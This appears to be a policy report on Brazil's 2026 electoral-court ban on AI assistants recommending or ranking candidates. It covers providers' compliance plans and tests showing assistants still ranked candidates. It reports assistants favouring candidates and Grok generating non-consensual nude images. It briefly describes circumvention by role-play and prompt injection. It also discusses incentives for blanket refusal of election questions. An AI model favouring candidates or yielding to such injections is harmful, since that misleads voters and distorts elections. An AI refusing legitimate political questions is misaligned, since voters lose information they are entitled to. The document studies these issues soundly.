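The draft that the TSE put out for comment in January 2026 had no ban on recommending candidates. It proposed two changes to article 28, one about candidates' web addresses and one about paid posts attacking the voting system. The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in its seven pages.

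The consultation ran from 19 to 30 January, and the court held hearings on the whole package of election rules from 3 to 5 February. IRIS (2026), a Brazilian internet-policy institute, complained that the online form accepted comments only on provisions in the draft. Contributors with other ideas filed them under unrelated provisions. The proposal that became items I and II was submitted as a comment on a rule that made candidates wait 48 hours before campaigning on a web address they had registered late.

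The TSE marked that proposal "partially accepted" in its table of contributions. The table does not name the proposer, but Boselli and colleagues write that several civil-society organisations, including Aláfia Lab, ARTIGO 19, IRIS and InternetLab, had suggested duties of this kind. Article 28 already required social networks to keep candidates' official accounts out of their automatic recommendations, except for paid boosting. The proposer argued that the same logic should apply to AI assistants because they now stand between voters and political information in a similar way. The stated aims were to avoid unfair asymmetries in public debate and to stop indirect forms of propaganda that the law does not provide for.

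The court kept the proposal's list of forbidden acts almost word for word. It extended the rule from providers of content-generation systems to providers of any AI system, and it added items III and IV. It also added the clause about the user's request. This was a large change, because without that clause a provider could have argued that the rule covered only unprompted recommendations.

The court rejected two proposals that help show what the ban leaves out. One would have stopped generative AI tools from selectively listing, organising or classifying candidates, their programmes, rankings or informal polls, and allowed them only to refer users to complete official lists and other official sources. The other would have required these tools to prevent or reduce the production of blatantly false claims that could harm the election. The court gave no reasons for rejecting either, except to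 note that the second seemed out of context where its author had filed it.

The second rejection left a gap, because items I and II are about partiality, while much of the evidence from civil-society groups was about errors. An assistant that gives every voter the wrong election date, or invents a criminal record for every candidate, does not favour anyone. *Contribuição Data Privacy Brasil Minuta Propaganda Eleitoral* (Bioni, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) cited a 2025 study by 22 media organisations, which found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers from widely used AI assistants and serious factual errors in 20%. Boselli and colleagues also worry that assistants may repeat false material that other AI systems wrote, and so make it look more credible.

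Members of Congress could also contribute to the consultation. Federal deputy Erika Hilton co-signed a contribution about platforms that suppress posts on drug policy, but Hilton's work on AI is closer to item III. Early in 2026, users of Grok, the assistant on the social network X, produced thousands of fake nude images of women and children, and Hilton joined a complaint about the images to Brazil's data-protection authority. Boselli and colleagues cite the scandal as a reason to welcome item III, since removing such an image later does not undo the humiliation.

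Nunes Marques, the rapporteur, said little about the ban beyond its aim of keeping algorithms out of voters' decisions. In his vote, he praised campaigning in the "real world" as immune to algorithms and to the manipulation common online, and described the package as an attempt to let debate flourish without threatening participants. Cármen Lúcia, then the court's president, had warned more bluntly in January that AI chatbots could lead to the "contamination" of the vote, according to The Star.

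### Hard cases

If a user directly asks for a voting recommendation, the assistant may not give one. Most political questions are less direct, and the text is clear about only some of them.

Suppose a voter asks an assistant for a quiz that matches their views to the parties. The assistant asks 20 questions and reports 80% agreement with one party and 55% with another. Item I forbids this because it ranks political parties, even at the voter's request. This is a little strange, because a newspaper could publish the same quiz using a simple formula that counts matching answers. Such a formula is hardly AI, and the resolution does not define "equivalent technology". In Germany, a public body called the Federal Agency for Civic Education runs a popular quiz of this kind, Wahl-O-Mat.

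A **neutral comparison of programmes** should be lawful, because the court rejected the proposal to stop assistants from organising programmes, and setting out what each candidate promises on health care doesn't recommend anybody. The difficulty is the word "prioritise", since some candidate has to come first, and an assistant that covers only the four leading presidential candidates has arguably prioritised them. Boselli and colleagues make this harder by paraphrasing item I as a ban on prioritising *information about* candidates. An assistant can include every presidential candidate in alphabetical order, but São Paulo alone has more than a thousand candidates for federal deputy in a typical election, so any answer of readable length about Congress has to leave most of them out.

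**Poll summaries** raise a similar problem, because a poll ranks candidates. An assistant that accurately reports a poll is repeating someone else's ranking, without giving a view on who deserves to win. The rejected proposal again offers some support for allowing this, but less than it seems to, because it used the word "enquetes". In Brazilian electoral law, that means informal straw polls, not the scientific surveys that firms must register with the electoral courts. The text therefore leaves the matter open. An assistant that always picked polls in which the same candidate led would be much easier to condemn under item II.

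"**Which candidate would cut my taxes?**" is probably the most important of these cases, since it is how people actually ask. An assistant could list what every candidate has said about income tax, which would be a comparison of programmes and fairly safe. It could predict who would really cut taxes, but that requires judging whose promises are credible, so it is an opinion and item II forbids it. It could also answer that only one candidate has promised a cut. That may be a fact, but giving one name to a voter who has just stated a preference looks a lot like a suggestion. The text does not settle whether this answer is allowed, and a judge could reasonably go either way.

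Item II is most sensibly read as covering what an assistant tells a voter as its own answer, not a speech it drafts for a candidate, even though a speech in praise of someone is a form of favouring. Item IV specifically forbids assistants to devise electoral advertising that amounts to violence against women, which would be pointless if item II already stopped them from writing any electoral advertising. The regulation also sets out how campaigns should label AI-made images and sound, and it allows them to run chatbots, so campaigns are plainly expected to use these tools. It is less clear how item II applies to campaign chatbots. A candidate may lawfully run a bot that asks for votes, but the company that supplies the underlying model might be an application provider whose AI system is recommending a candidate.

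Finally, an assistant might **refuse questions about one candidate only**. A provider could cause this by accident, for example with a filter that reacts to a surname that often appears in abusive messages. Item II covers indirect disfavouring and doesn't require intent, so a consistent pattern of such refusals would breach it. The refusals hide the candidate's scandals as well as achievements, so it may be unclear whether they favour or disfavour the candidate, but the item forbids both. Answers vary at random, so one refusal is weak evidence of a pattern, and the text doesn't specify how many are needed to establish one.

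### Evidence that chatbots change votes

Two papers published on 4 December 2025 give the best evidence that a conversation with a chatbot can change political opinions. The court adopted the ban after they came out, but Nunes Marques cites no research in his vote.

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments conducted around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, with 2,306 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. Participants said how they felt about the two leading candidates before and after chatting with an AI model. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for one of the two candidates, chosen at random for each participant. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

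In the United States, the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the measured effect of political advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. The model arguing for Donald Trump had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters. In Canada and Poland, the models moved the other side's supporters by about ten points.

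These are large effects for political persuasion, but a four-point shift on the 100-point scale does not mean that 4% of voters changed sides, since someone who moves from 10 to 14 is still a Trump voter. The participants had also agreed to have a political conversation, which many voters would abandon after the first message.

The other paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), appeared in *Science*. It was much larger, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, but it tested opinions on issues, not candidates. Extra training aimed at persuasion increased models' persuasive effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

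In both papers, the researchers told the models to persuade. The experiments therefore show what could happen if a provider secretly set up its assistant to support a candidate, and they make a strong case for a rule against that. They do not show that an assistant without such an instruction changes votes when it answers a question about taxes, or even when it names a candidate on request.

In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with one of three models over five exchanges. The researchers did not ask the models to support anyone, but the Democratic candidate's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This is much closer to ordinary use than an experiment that tells models to persuade. However, the study compares the same people before and after the conversation, and any serious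 discussion of an election might change people's minds. The models are also several generations old. A better test for the TSE's purposes would randomly assign voters to an ordinary assistant, an assistant that refuses political questions, or a plain search engine, and then compare how they vote.

In the *Nature* paper, the models persuaded mainly with factual claims and evidence, some of them false, and became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. But the ban is strictest about bare opinions and recommendations, and leaves the most room for factual answers. An assistant that selects true facts with a slight slant could move more votes than one that tells people whom to vote for, and it would be much harder to catch. The general clause in item II can cover such a slant, but only if someone can prove it.

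### Objections and replies

The most common worry about rules like this is that they cut voters off from useful information. Brazil has more than two dozen parties, and few people read their programmes. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found in British experiments with 2,858 people that conversations with AI improved political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did. In the TSE's consultation, several contributors made a related argument that the existing rule for social networks, which keeps candidates' accounts out of automatic recommendations, reduces the range of views people see and weakens their right to information. The court rejected their requests to delete that rule. The proposer of the ban modelled it on the same rule, so the argument also applies to the ban, though not completely. Accounts are harder to find when a social network doesn't recommend them, but voters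 can still ask an assistant about any candidate by name.

The simplest defence of the ban, that it stops advice and leaves information alone, depends on providers being willing to answer. A provider that lets its assistant discuss tax policy risks a complaint if the answer leans towards a candidate, while a provider that refuses all questions about elections risks nothing under § 1º-C, which contains no duty to answer. Google had already restricted Gemini's answers about elections in 2024, before Brazil had any rule on the subject. A vague line between a comparison and a suggestion makes a blanket refusal more attractive. Supporters can answer that silence is better than invented facts, and that a refusal can point voters to the electoral court's site. That argument was stronger when assistants made more mistakes. The court could reduce the problem with little effort by publishing examples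 of answers it considers lawful, beginning with the comparison of programmes.

The ban also raises a free expression problem, because it restricts the voter who wants advice as well as the provider. The same regulation protects identifiable voters who express their views online, unless they insult a candidate or spread known falsehoods. A friend or a stranger online may therefore tell the voter in Recife whom to support, but an assistant may not.

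The best reply is that a friend advises a few people while one assistant may advise millions, so its recommendations could affect equality between candidates. Like the comparison to broadcasters, this is a stronger argument for banning a hidden, consistent slant than for banning a match that the voter requested. The court could have banned the slant and allowed requested matches as long as the assistant applied the same method to every candidate. It chose the broader rule when it added the clause about user requests, and it has not explained why the narrower one would have failed.

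The main free-expression group in this debate, ARTIGO 19, took the court's side. It is the Brazilian branch of an international anti-censorship organisation. In their joint note, Boselli and colleagues, who work for ARTIGO 19, Aláfia Lab and IRIS, call § 1º-C very welcome. Besides worrying about hidden errors and bias, they argue that people with little media literacy may trust a wrong answer. Their list of problems with the resolution includes the deadlines for synthetic content and the burden of proof, but not items I and II. Their support carries some weight because these groups readily criticise the court elsewhere in the note. But they had asked for the rule, and they do not discuss the risk of blanket refusals or explain why a voter's request should make no difference.

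The ban may also help candidates whom voters already know. Brazil gives out most free television and radio time according to how many seats each party holds in the Chamber of Deputies, so a new party gets very little. An assistant that matched voters' views to candidates' policies could introduce them to a candidate they had never heard of. If it refuses to recommend anyone, voters will probably choose candidates they have seen on television.

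However, assistants could just as easily make this worse. Their training data and search results contain far more about famous politicians, so an assistant that suggests three names will tend to suggest famous ones. Even a carefully designed tool can have this problem. In 2019 a court in Cologne ordered a halt to Wahl-O-Mat because it let users compare their answers with only eight parties at a time, which the judges thought disadvantaged smaller parties. The operator soon brought it back after settling with the small party that had sued. The Brazilian ban could protect lesser-known candidates or hurt them, depending on which names assistants would give without it. Researchers can measure that by asking assistants to recommend candidates.

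## Compliance plans and cooperation agreements

The resolution that banned recommendations in March 2026 also created a duty for providers to write compliance plans, in which they tell the TSE how they will meet their electoral duties and how the court can check this. X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), which covers the social network X and its assistant Grok, quotes the new duty in a footnote, from article 125-B of the standing regulation. A plan must set out measures for each electoral duty, with measurable indicators, deadlines and expected results. Artigo 19 (2026) counts the duty to write plans among the resolution's improvements.

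Article 125-B left the details to the TSE's president, Nunes Marques. He did not sign them until 27 July, although the ban had been in force since 4 March. He issued them in Portaria 463, an administrative order that the president issues alone. The TSE (2026) published the order on 30 July and gave providers 17 days to explain how they were complying with the ban. The deadline, 16 August, was the first day of official campaigning.

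### Who has to file

The order covers platforms that carry other people's political content, messaging services with public channels or open groups, and services that let users generate synthetic content with AI. A provider has to file if it has more than five million monthly active users in Brazil, counting every service in the same corporate group. An assistant owned by a big social-media company therefore passes the threshold easily, while an independent one has to file only if its own users exceed five million.

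The TSE can order a smaller provider to file a simplified plan if its service has a significant impact on the election. Email, video meetings, non-profit encyclopaedias, scientific repositories and open-source software platforms are exempt. So are services that mainly offer edited or licensed content, so a newspaper with a chatbot on its site probably doesn't have to file. The exemption covers only filing, and the newspaper still has to obey the ban. The ban also applies to the "mini-techs" that worry Michelotti and Dourado, most of which will have far fewer than five million users.

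### What the public sees and what the court sees

Each provider writes a single plan with a public layer and a restricted layer. The public layer must list every measure, with what it does, which duty it serves, and an aggregate indicator of its results. The order defines that indicator as a metric showing how far the measure achieved its aim in a given period, so a description of a process is not enough. The restricted layer holds the technical documents, test methods, logs and detailed data. Only staff and collaborators whom the TSE has formally designated may read it, and the TSE must log their access.

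On paper, the order does not accept generic commitments or abstract descriptions of company policy, and a provider may not restate its legal duty as the expected result. The provider's own word is also not enough to prove compliance. However, providers choose their own technical means, and the expected results are not guarantees about things beyond the providers' reasonable control.

A provider may also withhold information from the court, even in the restricted layer. It must identify the information and give one of three reasons: the information is a trade secret, another country's law prohibits disclosing it, or it is technically impossible to put into words or documents. The third reason could matter a great deal for AI, because nobody can fully write down why a language model gives one answer rather than another. A provider could therefore honestly use it to withhold what the court most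 wants to know.

The TSE's president rules on each refusal. If he accepts the reason, the provider has complied. If he rejects it, the court publicly records a partial failure on that item, but the order does not force the provider to hand over the information. The president must reject refusals that would together make supervision meaningless.

The president can also order a technical audit, which must stay within the limits set in his decision. Two articles of the order call this audit "independent", but the article that creates it has the TSE conduct it. The audit is therefore independent of the provider but not of the court that wrote the rules and judges the cases.

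### Article 15 and OpenAI's answers

Article 15 of the order covers generative AI and has five items. OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), which runs to more than 70 pages and centres on ChatGPT, lists 35 measures under this article alone.

**Favouring candidates.** Item I calls for the technical safeguards that stop a system from giving opinions or generating content that favours a candidate or party, or that recommends a vote. The ban also covers ranking candidates and treating one unfavourably, which item I doesn't mention, so a plan could fully satisfy item I without addressing either.

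OpenAI uses several safeguards rather than a single election filter. The Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, calls for ChatGPT to be objective where people expect objectivity and to avoid taking political sides. Its usage policies prohibit mass campaign messaging and election interference. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse prohibited requests and runs automated classifiers that can flag or block a question or an answer.

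Most of this concerns people who want to use ChatGPT to persuade others. In one of the plan's examples, a user asks for messages urging a group of voters to support a candidate, and ChatGPT refuses. The public version has no example of a voter asking whom to vote for, which is the case the TSE wrote its rule for. OpenAI promises only "adequate treatment" of requests for rankings and voting recommendations, which could mean a refusal, a neutral summary or something else.

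For these safeguards, the plan cites the December 2025 Model Spec and the October 2025 usage policies, which also predate the ban. Another article of the order calls for providers to identify any changes they made to their terms to comply, and OpenAI replies that its existing terms already contain the relevant restrictions. OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT for Brazil in ways it describes only to the court, but the public version of the plan lists no such change.

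OpenAI lets campaigns use ChatGPT to brainstorm slogans and draft speeches that a person will deliver, but only if this doesn't involve favouring a candidate in breach of Brazilian electoral law. This condition is hard to apply because campaign slogans are meant to favour a candidate. The sensible reading of the ban allows this kind of drafting, but item I refers to generating content that favours candidates, which makes that reading harder to defend. The TSE could add a sentence clarifying whether the ban covers such drafting.

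**Sexual and gender-based abuse.** Item II calls for safeguards against sexual content that shows candidates without their consent, and against electoral advertising that amounts to political violence against women. OpenAI says classifiers screen users' image requests and block prohibited ones before they reach the image model. It says a second model then checks any uploaded picture and the finished image, and blocks an image that breaks the rules before the user sees it. These checks are the most concrete part of the plan, probably because companies have dealt with such images for years and it is fairly clear what counts as one. The plan has little on written advertising that attacks women beyond its general rules against threats, harassment and defamation.

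**Circumvention.** Item III covers users who try to get around the safeguards. A user might ask an assistant to play a character in a novel who explains how she will vote, or hide an instruction in a web page the assistant will read, which is called prompt injection. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by their source, so that its own rules override a user's request and text from web pages or uploaded files has no authority by default. It also pays outsiders who report weaknesses, and it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 AI chips to run automated attacks against its GPT-5.6 model.

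That is a lot of testing, but the testers were looking for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get an assistant to produce all kinds of forbidden content. Getting an assistant to hint at a favourite candidate is much easier than getting it to explain how to make a weapon, and success at preventing one is weak evidence of success at preventing the other.

Item IV requires providers to describe how they label synthetic content and how visible the label is. OpenAI attaches signed metadata about a picture's origin to the file. Uploading or editing the file can remove this metadata, so the company also hides a watermark called SynthID in the image itself. Anyone can upload a picture to a public tool that checks for both. Neither is visible to a voter scrolling past the picture, so they help journalists and platforms more than voters. ChatGPT's text has no watermark.

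**Stress tests.** Item V covers whether, and how often, the provider tests its safeguards before and during the election. OpenAI describes a test of political bias with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five wordings of each topic ranging from ordinary to emotionally charged. Another language model grades the answers for five faults, including personal political opinions, lopsided coverage and unjustified refusals to discuss politics. The company reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones, and that fewer than 0.01% of a sample of real ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias.

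The second figure could still amount to many biased answers. At the 140 million messages a day that Michelotti and Dourado report for Brazil, 0.01% would be up to 14,000 a day. More importantly, most of those messages have nothing to do with politics and could hardly be biased. If 1% of the messages were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that one political answer in a hundred was biased. The public plan doesn't give the rate for political questions, or any result for Brazilian candidates. The figures are also for GPT-5, while the account of the attacks is about GPT-5.6.

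A more awkward problem is that this test counts an unjustified refusal to discuss politics as a fault, while the TSE's ban makes refusal the safest response for a provider. OpenAI's approach is better for voters who want information, but the company's main evidence of neutrality depends partly on ChatGPT engaging with questions that carry legal risk in Brazil.

### What OpenAI will not promise

Early in the plan, OpenAI warns that its safeguards cannot remove every risk or guarantee error-free answers. It writes that, with current technology, such a guarantee is "irreconcilable with the nature of AI models".

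This is true of every provider's assistant, and OpenAI deserves credit for telling the court so. But it leaves the ban in an odd position, because the ban makes no allowance for occasional mistakes and the provider of the largest assistant has said in advance that there will be some. The order deals with this reasonably well by asking for diligence and measurable progress, but the president's approval of a plan gives the provider no presumption of innocence if someone later complains about an answer.

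OpenAI's plan also excludes products that other companies build on its models through its API, because OpenAI does not control what they add. The company treats material that outside apps supply within ChatGPT as the supplier's responsibility. It also argues that ChatGPT is not subject to the order's sections on proactive moderation, coordinated fake accounts, the blackout period around the vote, paid political advertising, campaign use of personal data or recommendation systems.

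Most of those arguments are convincing, since ChatGPT is not a social network. Excluding the API is more troublesome. A start-up that builds a voting guide for Brazilians on a rented OpenAI model is bound by the ban, but it will rarely have five million users, so it files no plan, and OpenAI's plan doesn't cover it. The order allows this, so nobody has to tell the court about the assistants it is least likely to know of.

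### How the other plans compare

On 3 September, Mendes (2026) reported in *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* that eleven platforms had filed plans. The order doesn't list the providers above the threshold or make them publish their Brazilian user numbers, so an outsider cannot work out how many should have filed or which ones failed to. The order also sets no deadline for the president to finish assessing the plans, and a provider that filed on time keeps its provisional accreditation to sell political promotion until the review ends.

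The electoral courts' website hosts the public versions from OpenAI, X Brasil and Google. They differ enough to make comparison difficult.

X's plan comes from its Brazilian subsidiary, which states that it has no technical or legal means of intervening in how X or Grok works. Those powers belong to the foreign companies that operate the network and to SpaceXAI, which develops Grok. X Brasil promises to coordinate with them, but it cannot itself carry out the commitments it signed, which would matter if the court tried to enforce them.

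X was more open than OpenAI about risk. The order requires a matrix that rates each risk to the election. OpenAI redacted its entire matrix, but X Brasil published one in its court filing, with twelve risks ranging from fake accounts to politically motivated requests from governments. X Brasil rates every risk "low" or "negligible" once its controls are in place. It lowers the rating for synthetic media, including deepfakes, from high to low, which is confident given that the company's assistant had produced thousands of fake nude images at the start of the year.

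The twelve risks do not include Grok recommending a candidate. Grok appears mostly as a remedy, since the plan lists the button that asks Grok to explain a post among its measures against misleading election information. The plan puts Grok's own safeguards in a separate section, and its summary mentions filtered training data, refusal policies, filters on questions and answers, and adversarial testing. X Brasil expected all its election controls to be fully working by 4 October, the day of the first round.

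Google's *Plano de Conformidade* covers YouTube, Google Search and the Gemini assistant. It also covers AI Mode and AI Overviews, the features that put Gemini's answers inside Search. Including them is important because a voter who types a candidate's name into Google may get an AI-written summary without choosing to consult an assistant. This makes the plan's scope better than a narrow reading of "assistant" would have required.

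Google organised its plan around its own policies and reporting tools, whereas OpenAI went through the order article by article. Google argues that it fulfils the duties in the TSE's resolution by having and applying these policies, including those it wrote for worldwide use. One example is YouTube's rule against videos that give a false voting date, which governs what people publish and doesn't cover what Gemini tells a voter. Under the order, descriptions of general policy are insufficient, so the TSE would have good grounds to ask Google for more wherever its plan relies on them.

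Meta's *Inteligência Artificial* is a guide to AI on Facebook and Instagram during the 2026 elections, not a compliance plan. It opens with the more than US$30 billion that Meta has invested in safety and security since 2016, and it says the information may change as the services do. The guide can be useful to campaigns, but it covers the two social networks, so it is no basis for comparing Meta's AI assistant with ChatGPT or Grok.

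### A provider that files nothing

Suppose a foreign company offers an assistant with eight million monthly users in Brazil, sells no political advertising, and ignores the 16 August deadline. The order has several consequences for the company.

The first is publicity, since the TSE's website names the company as a defaulter until it files. That could embarrass a company that sells to Brazilian banks or schools, but few voters will stop using an assistant because of a notice on a court's website.

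It also comes automatically under direct regulatory supervision, which lets the TSE demand, duty by duty, the information that should have been in the plan. This is the strongest part of the order, because the court can choose its own questions and repeat them during the campaign. It can also use the answers as evidence in later proceedings. The weakness is time. If the court notified the company on Monday 17 August and let it use every deadline, the calendar would look like this:

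- **24 August:** the company's five working days to file a late plan run out.
- **25 August:** the court asks how the assistant avoids recommending candidates.
- **9 September:** the minimum ten working days for an answer end.
- **16 September:** a five-day extension for technically complex requests ends, and the company sends a page of generalities.
- **17 September:** the court records a failure on that item and asks again.
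- **1 October:** the second deadline ends, three days before the vote.

The court could start sooner but cannot shorten the ten-day period. By the end, the company has two marks against it and has disclosed nothing useful.

The next consequence barely affects our assistant's provider, because it has never sold paid promotion of political content. A provider that misses the deadline cannot get the accreditation and registration it needs to sell such promotion until the court approves its late plan. A provider that files on time gets both provisionally, but loses them if the court finds its plan unfit. Being unable to sell this promotion is a real penalty for a platform that earns money from campaigns, and it is the only penalty mentioned in article 125-B itself.

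The one exception concerns paid political advertising. If the court finds that a paid political advertisement ran on the service, the provider has to meet the duties of a platform that carries political advertising, even if its terms ban it. Its only defence is to show, in its compliance plan, that it had taken documented steps to prevent this. This gives a provider a reason to file a plan if its assistant carries ordinary advertising, as OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT does in limited contexts, but not if it carries none.

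The order sets no fine, but a breach may lead to proceedings under article 96 of the Elections Law, through a fast-track complaint called a representação. For this company, that is the only consequence that could end in a judge's order. However, someone entitled to file the complaint must do so, and a rival campaign has little reason to use its lawyers' time on a missing document when they could be challenging an opponent's video.

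If the company changes its mind and files the plan late, the order contradicts itself about when direct supervision ends. One paragraph ends it as soon as the court receives the plan, but the next continues it until the court has finished its analysis.

So the penalties are strongest for companies that sell political advertising and weakest for those that only provide an assistant, although the ban on recommendations is mainly about assistants. A company that cared only about the penalties in the order might well not file a compliance plan, since a plan gives it no immunity and gives its opponents something to quote. Yet OpenAI and X both filed, even though both prohibit political advertising in Brazil. They presumably care about their relations with a court that can issue orders against them. X has particular reason to, because the Supreme Federal Court blocked it across Brazil for more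 than a month in 2024. Companies with less to lose in Brazil may not file.

All providers that had to file a plan must also send the court a final report by 19 December 2026, giving the result of each measure and explaining any important departures from the plan. Most of the other required information, such as the numbers of posts moderated, cases sent to fact-checkers and fake networks dismantled, suits social networks. Providers do not have to state how often an assistant recommended a candidate. The report is due almost eight weeks after the run-off, too late to help anyone who voted in 2026, though it can still improve the rules for 2028. The only thing providers must report sooner is an extraordinary risk to the election, within three days of discovering it.

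### The cooperation agreements

In July 2026 the TSE also made cooperation agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude assistant) and ElevenLabs (which makes synthetic voices). These agreements are voluntary, whereas a provider above the threshold must file a plan. Portaria 463 sets penalties for missing or inadequate plans, but none for withdrawing from an agreement or doing less than the court hoped.

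The agreements can still be valuable for companies the order doesn't apply to. A voice-cloning company with a small Brazilian audience may never have to file a plan, yet one convincing fake recording of a candidate could do more harm than many chatbot answers. An agreement at least gives the court a contact at the company.

The court's relationship with Google illustrates such cooperation. The TSE's 2026 memorandum of understanding with Google Brasil starts from the danger that false and fraudulent information poses to democracy (TSE, 2026). Google describes its partnership with the TSE, which dates from 2014, as the backbone of its election work in Brazil. Under a programme that began in 2022, popular YouTube creators meet the justices and technical staff to learn how the voting machines work and how people can audit them, then explain this to their audiences. This worthwhile work spreads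 accurate information about voting, but it does nothing to stop an assistant from favouring a candidate.

In its plan, OpenAI also committed to showing live vote counts from the Associated Press in ChatGPT on election night in Brazil, and to linking answers about the election to their sources. Neither the ban nor article 15 requires these measures. OpenAI correctly doesn't list its agreement with the TSE among the safeguards it names in its answer to article 15, because a promise to cooperate is not a technical safeguard.

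Cooperation creates a risk for the court, because the court depends on these companies for help during the campaign, supervises their plans, and may have to judge complaints against them. Portaria 463 lets the president set up a monitoring commission for tense periods, and providers may sit on it alongside academics and civil-society groups. Outside members cannot see restricted information. The commission would help the court respond quickly to a crisis, but it would be a poor place to decide whether one of its own members had broken the rules.

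The TSE also has its own AI information tool for voters, to which providers can refer people who ask when or how to vote. The tool is less useful for comparing candidates, because the court judges their disputes and has to be careful about describing their programmes. The order exempts services that make public-sector data available, so the tool would probably not need a compliance plan even if it had enough users. Official AI tools can make mistakes too, and the TSE would set a good example by publishing its own tool's error rates.

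### What an outsider can check

A few claims in the plans are easy to test. Anyone can make a picture with ChatGPT and check it for origin metadata with software that OpenAI doesn't control. Anyone can also use the reporting channels, which OpenAI describes on a help page about the Brazilian election. X Brasil points out that the main code of its recommendation system is public, but readers can't tell whether X runs the published code.

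The central claim, that an assistant doesn't favour candidates, is much harder to check from the plans. OpenAI redacted the column on monitoring and evidence of results for all 35 of its article 15 measures, and for two of them it redacted everything, including the name. This is hard to reconcile with the order, which bars providers from hiding an entire measure and requires them to publish an indicator of each measure's results. OpenAI could argue that some figures will exist only after the election and belong in the December report, but that wouldn't explain why it redacted the names of two measures.

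The visible column, which lists expected results, is not much help. For the Model Spec, the expected result is that ChatGPT operates under principles designed to avoid an independent political agenda. No answer from ChatGPT could disprove this, because it is a statement about the design. If the expected result were instead that ChatGPT would decline to name a candidate in at least 99 of 100 direct requests in Portuguese, a journalist could test it in an afternoon.

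Some of the secrecy comes from the TSE. Article 15 keeps the specific results of stress tests in the restricted layer and excludes them from the final report. There is good reason to hide the prompts that succeeded, since people could copy them, but much less reason to hide how often the safeguards failed. The court could publish that rate for each assistant without revealing any prompts.

The TSE can see far more, and an attentive court with good technical staff could learn a lot from the restricted layer and an audit. But the public then has to trust the court's judgement of evidence that nobody else may examine. The most direct way for outsiders to find out whether an assistant recommends candidates is to ask it many times, in different ways.

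## Tests of what assistants say about candidates

Several groups tested AI assistants in Portuguese between March and October 2026, and their findings look contradictory. TSE staff were satisfied with how the assistants behaved, while one research institute found that the assistants ranked candidates in nine out of ten answers. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a ranking. An assistant that declines to choose a candidate often still lists the main ones in some order and comments on each.

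The tests checked for factual errors, bias towards one side, and outright recommendations. The ban covers bias and recommendations but not factual errors.

### Rankings and recommendations

In April, a few weeks after the ban took effect, the news agency AFP asked AI assistants who the "best candidates for the 2026 elections" would be, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all replied with rankings. As The Star reported, ChatGPT's "technically" best options were Romeu Zema and Tarcísio de Freitas, who had already ruled out running for president. Lula ranked between second and fifth, and Flávio Bolsonaro ranked last or did not appear. OpenAI told AFP that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates. AFP did not say how many times it had asked, so its test shows that assistants could give such answers but not how often they did.

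The Observatório IA nas Eleições, a project of Data Privacy Brasil and Aláfia Lab, put 14 identical prompts to five assistants in the same month. According to Bahia Notícias' *Chatbots de IA ignoram normas do TSE e tentam influenciar eleitores* (2026), most ranked the candidates when asked who was best on the economy, public security or education. Meta AI sometimes avoided ranking candidates directly, but changed the order of the names in later answers. Carla Rodrigues, who coordinates the project, argued that technical limits alone could not explain such results a month after the ban. Her argument is fair for questions this direct, which a filter can easily catch. But Aláfia Lab had asked the TSE for rules on AI providers, so it was not a neutral judge of whether providers were following them.

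ITS Rio has the most useful data because it asked nearly the same questions before and after the ban. It opened a new free account with each of seven assistants and started a new conversation for every question. It asked who the presidential candidates were, whom to vote for, and who was best overall and on crime, health and the economy. It also asked who the best candidate for governor was in five states. The table shows the share of answers that ranked or prioritised candidates.

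| Assistant | March, before the ban | May, after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

ITS Rio points out that the average rose when the ban should have lowered it. But Meta AI accounts for the whole increase, and the average for the other six assistants fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. Meta AI was blocking election questions in March. Meta replaced the underlying model in early April, which ITS Rio suggests may explain the change.

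The samples are also very small. Every percentage for May is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests that ITS Rio graded one answer to each of 11 questions. If so, ChatGPT's increase from 82% to 91% came from a single answer. DeepSeek's drop was larger, from eight answers to four, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five. Only Meta AI's change is clearly too big to be chance.

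No court had yet interpreted the ban, so ITS Rio also chose a strict definition and counted any ranking of candidates as a violation, whatever the criterion. This included listing candidates by their standing in the polls, although the ban's text leaves open whether it covers poll summaries.

Some of the answers would break the ban on almost any reading. Grok answered a question about crime with a "practical recommendation" to consider Ronaldo Caiado, who it said had the best proven record of any candidate in reducing violence in a state. When asked for the best candidate for governor of São Paulo, Perplexity named Freitas as the "strongest", partly because the betting site Polymarket gave him an 82.5% chance of winning. The month before, Brazil had banned betting contracts on elections. DeepSeek declined to answer a similar question and referred the user to the electoral courts.

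ITS Rio also found that few assistants mentioned presidential hopefuls with low poll numbers, such as Samara Martins and Hertz Dias. This finding supports the suspicion that assistants' suggestions mostly help famous candidates.

In July, ITS Rio extended the test to the governors' races in all 26 states and the Federal District, and the share of answers with rankings reached 90%, according to Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with May's because far more of the questions were about governors. The title of Alves (2026), *IAs violam regra eleitoral em 90% das respostas analisadas*, presents it as the share of answers that violate the electoral rule, but that is true only if ITS Rio's strict definition is the right one. Correio da Manhã's *Elerj debate o uso da IA em pesquisas e propagandas eleitorais* (2026) quotes Maíra Villela Almeida, a legal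 researcher at FGV Justiça, as saying in late July that four of the seven main tools were still ranking candidates.

### Factual errors

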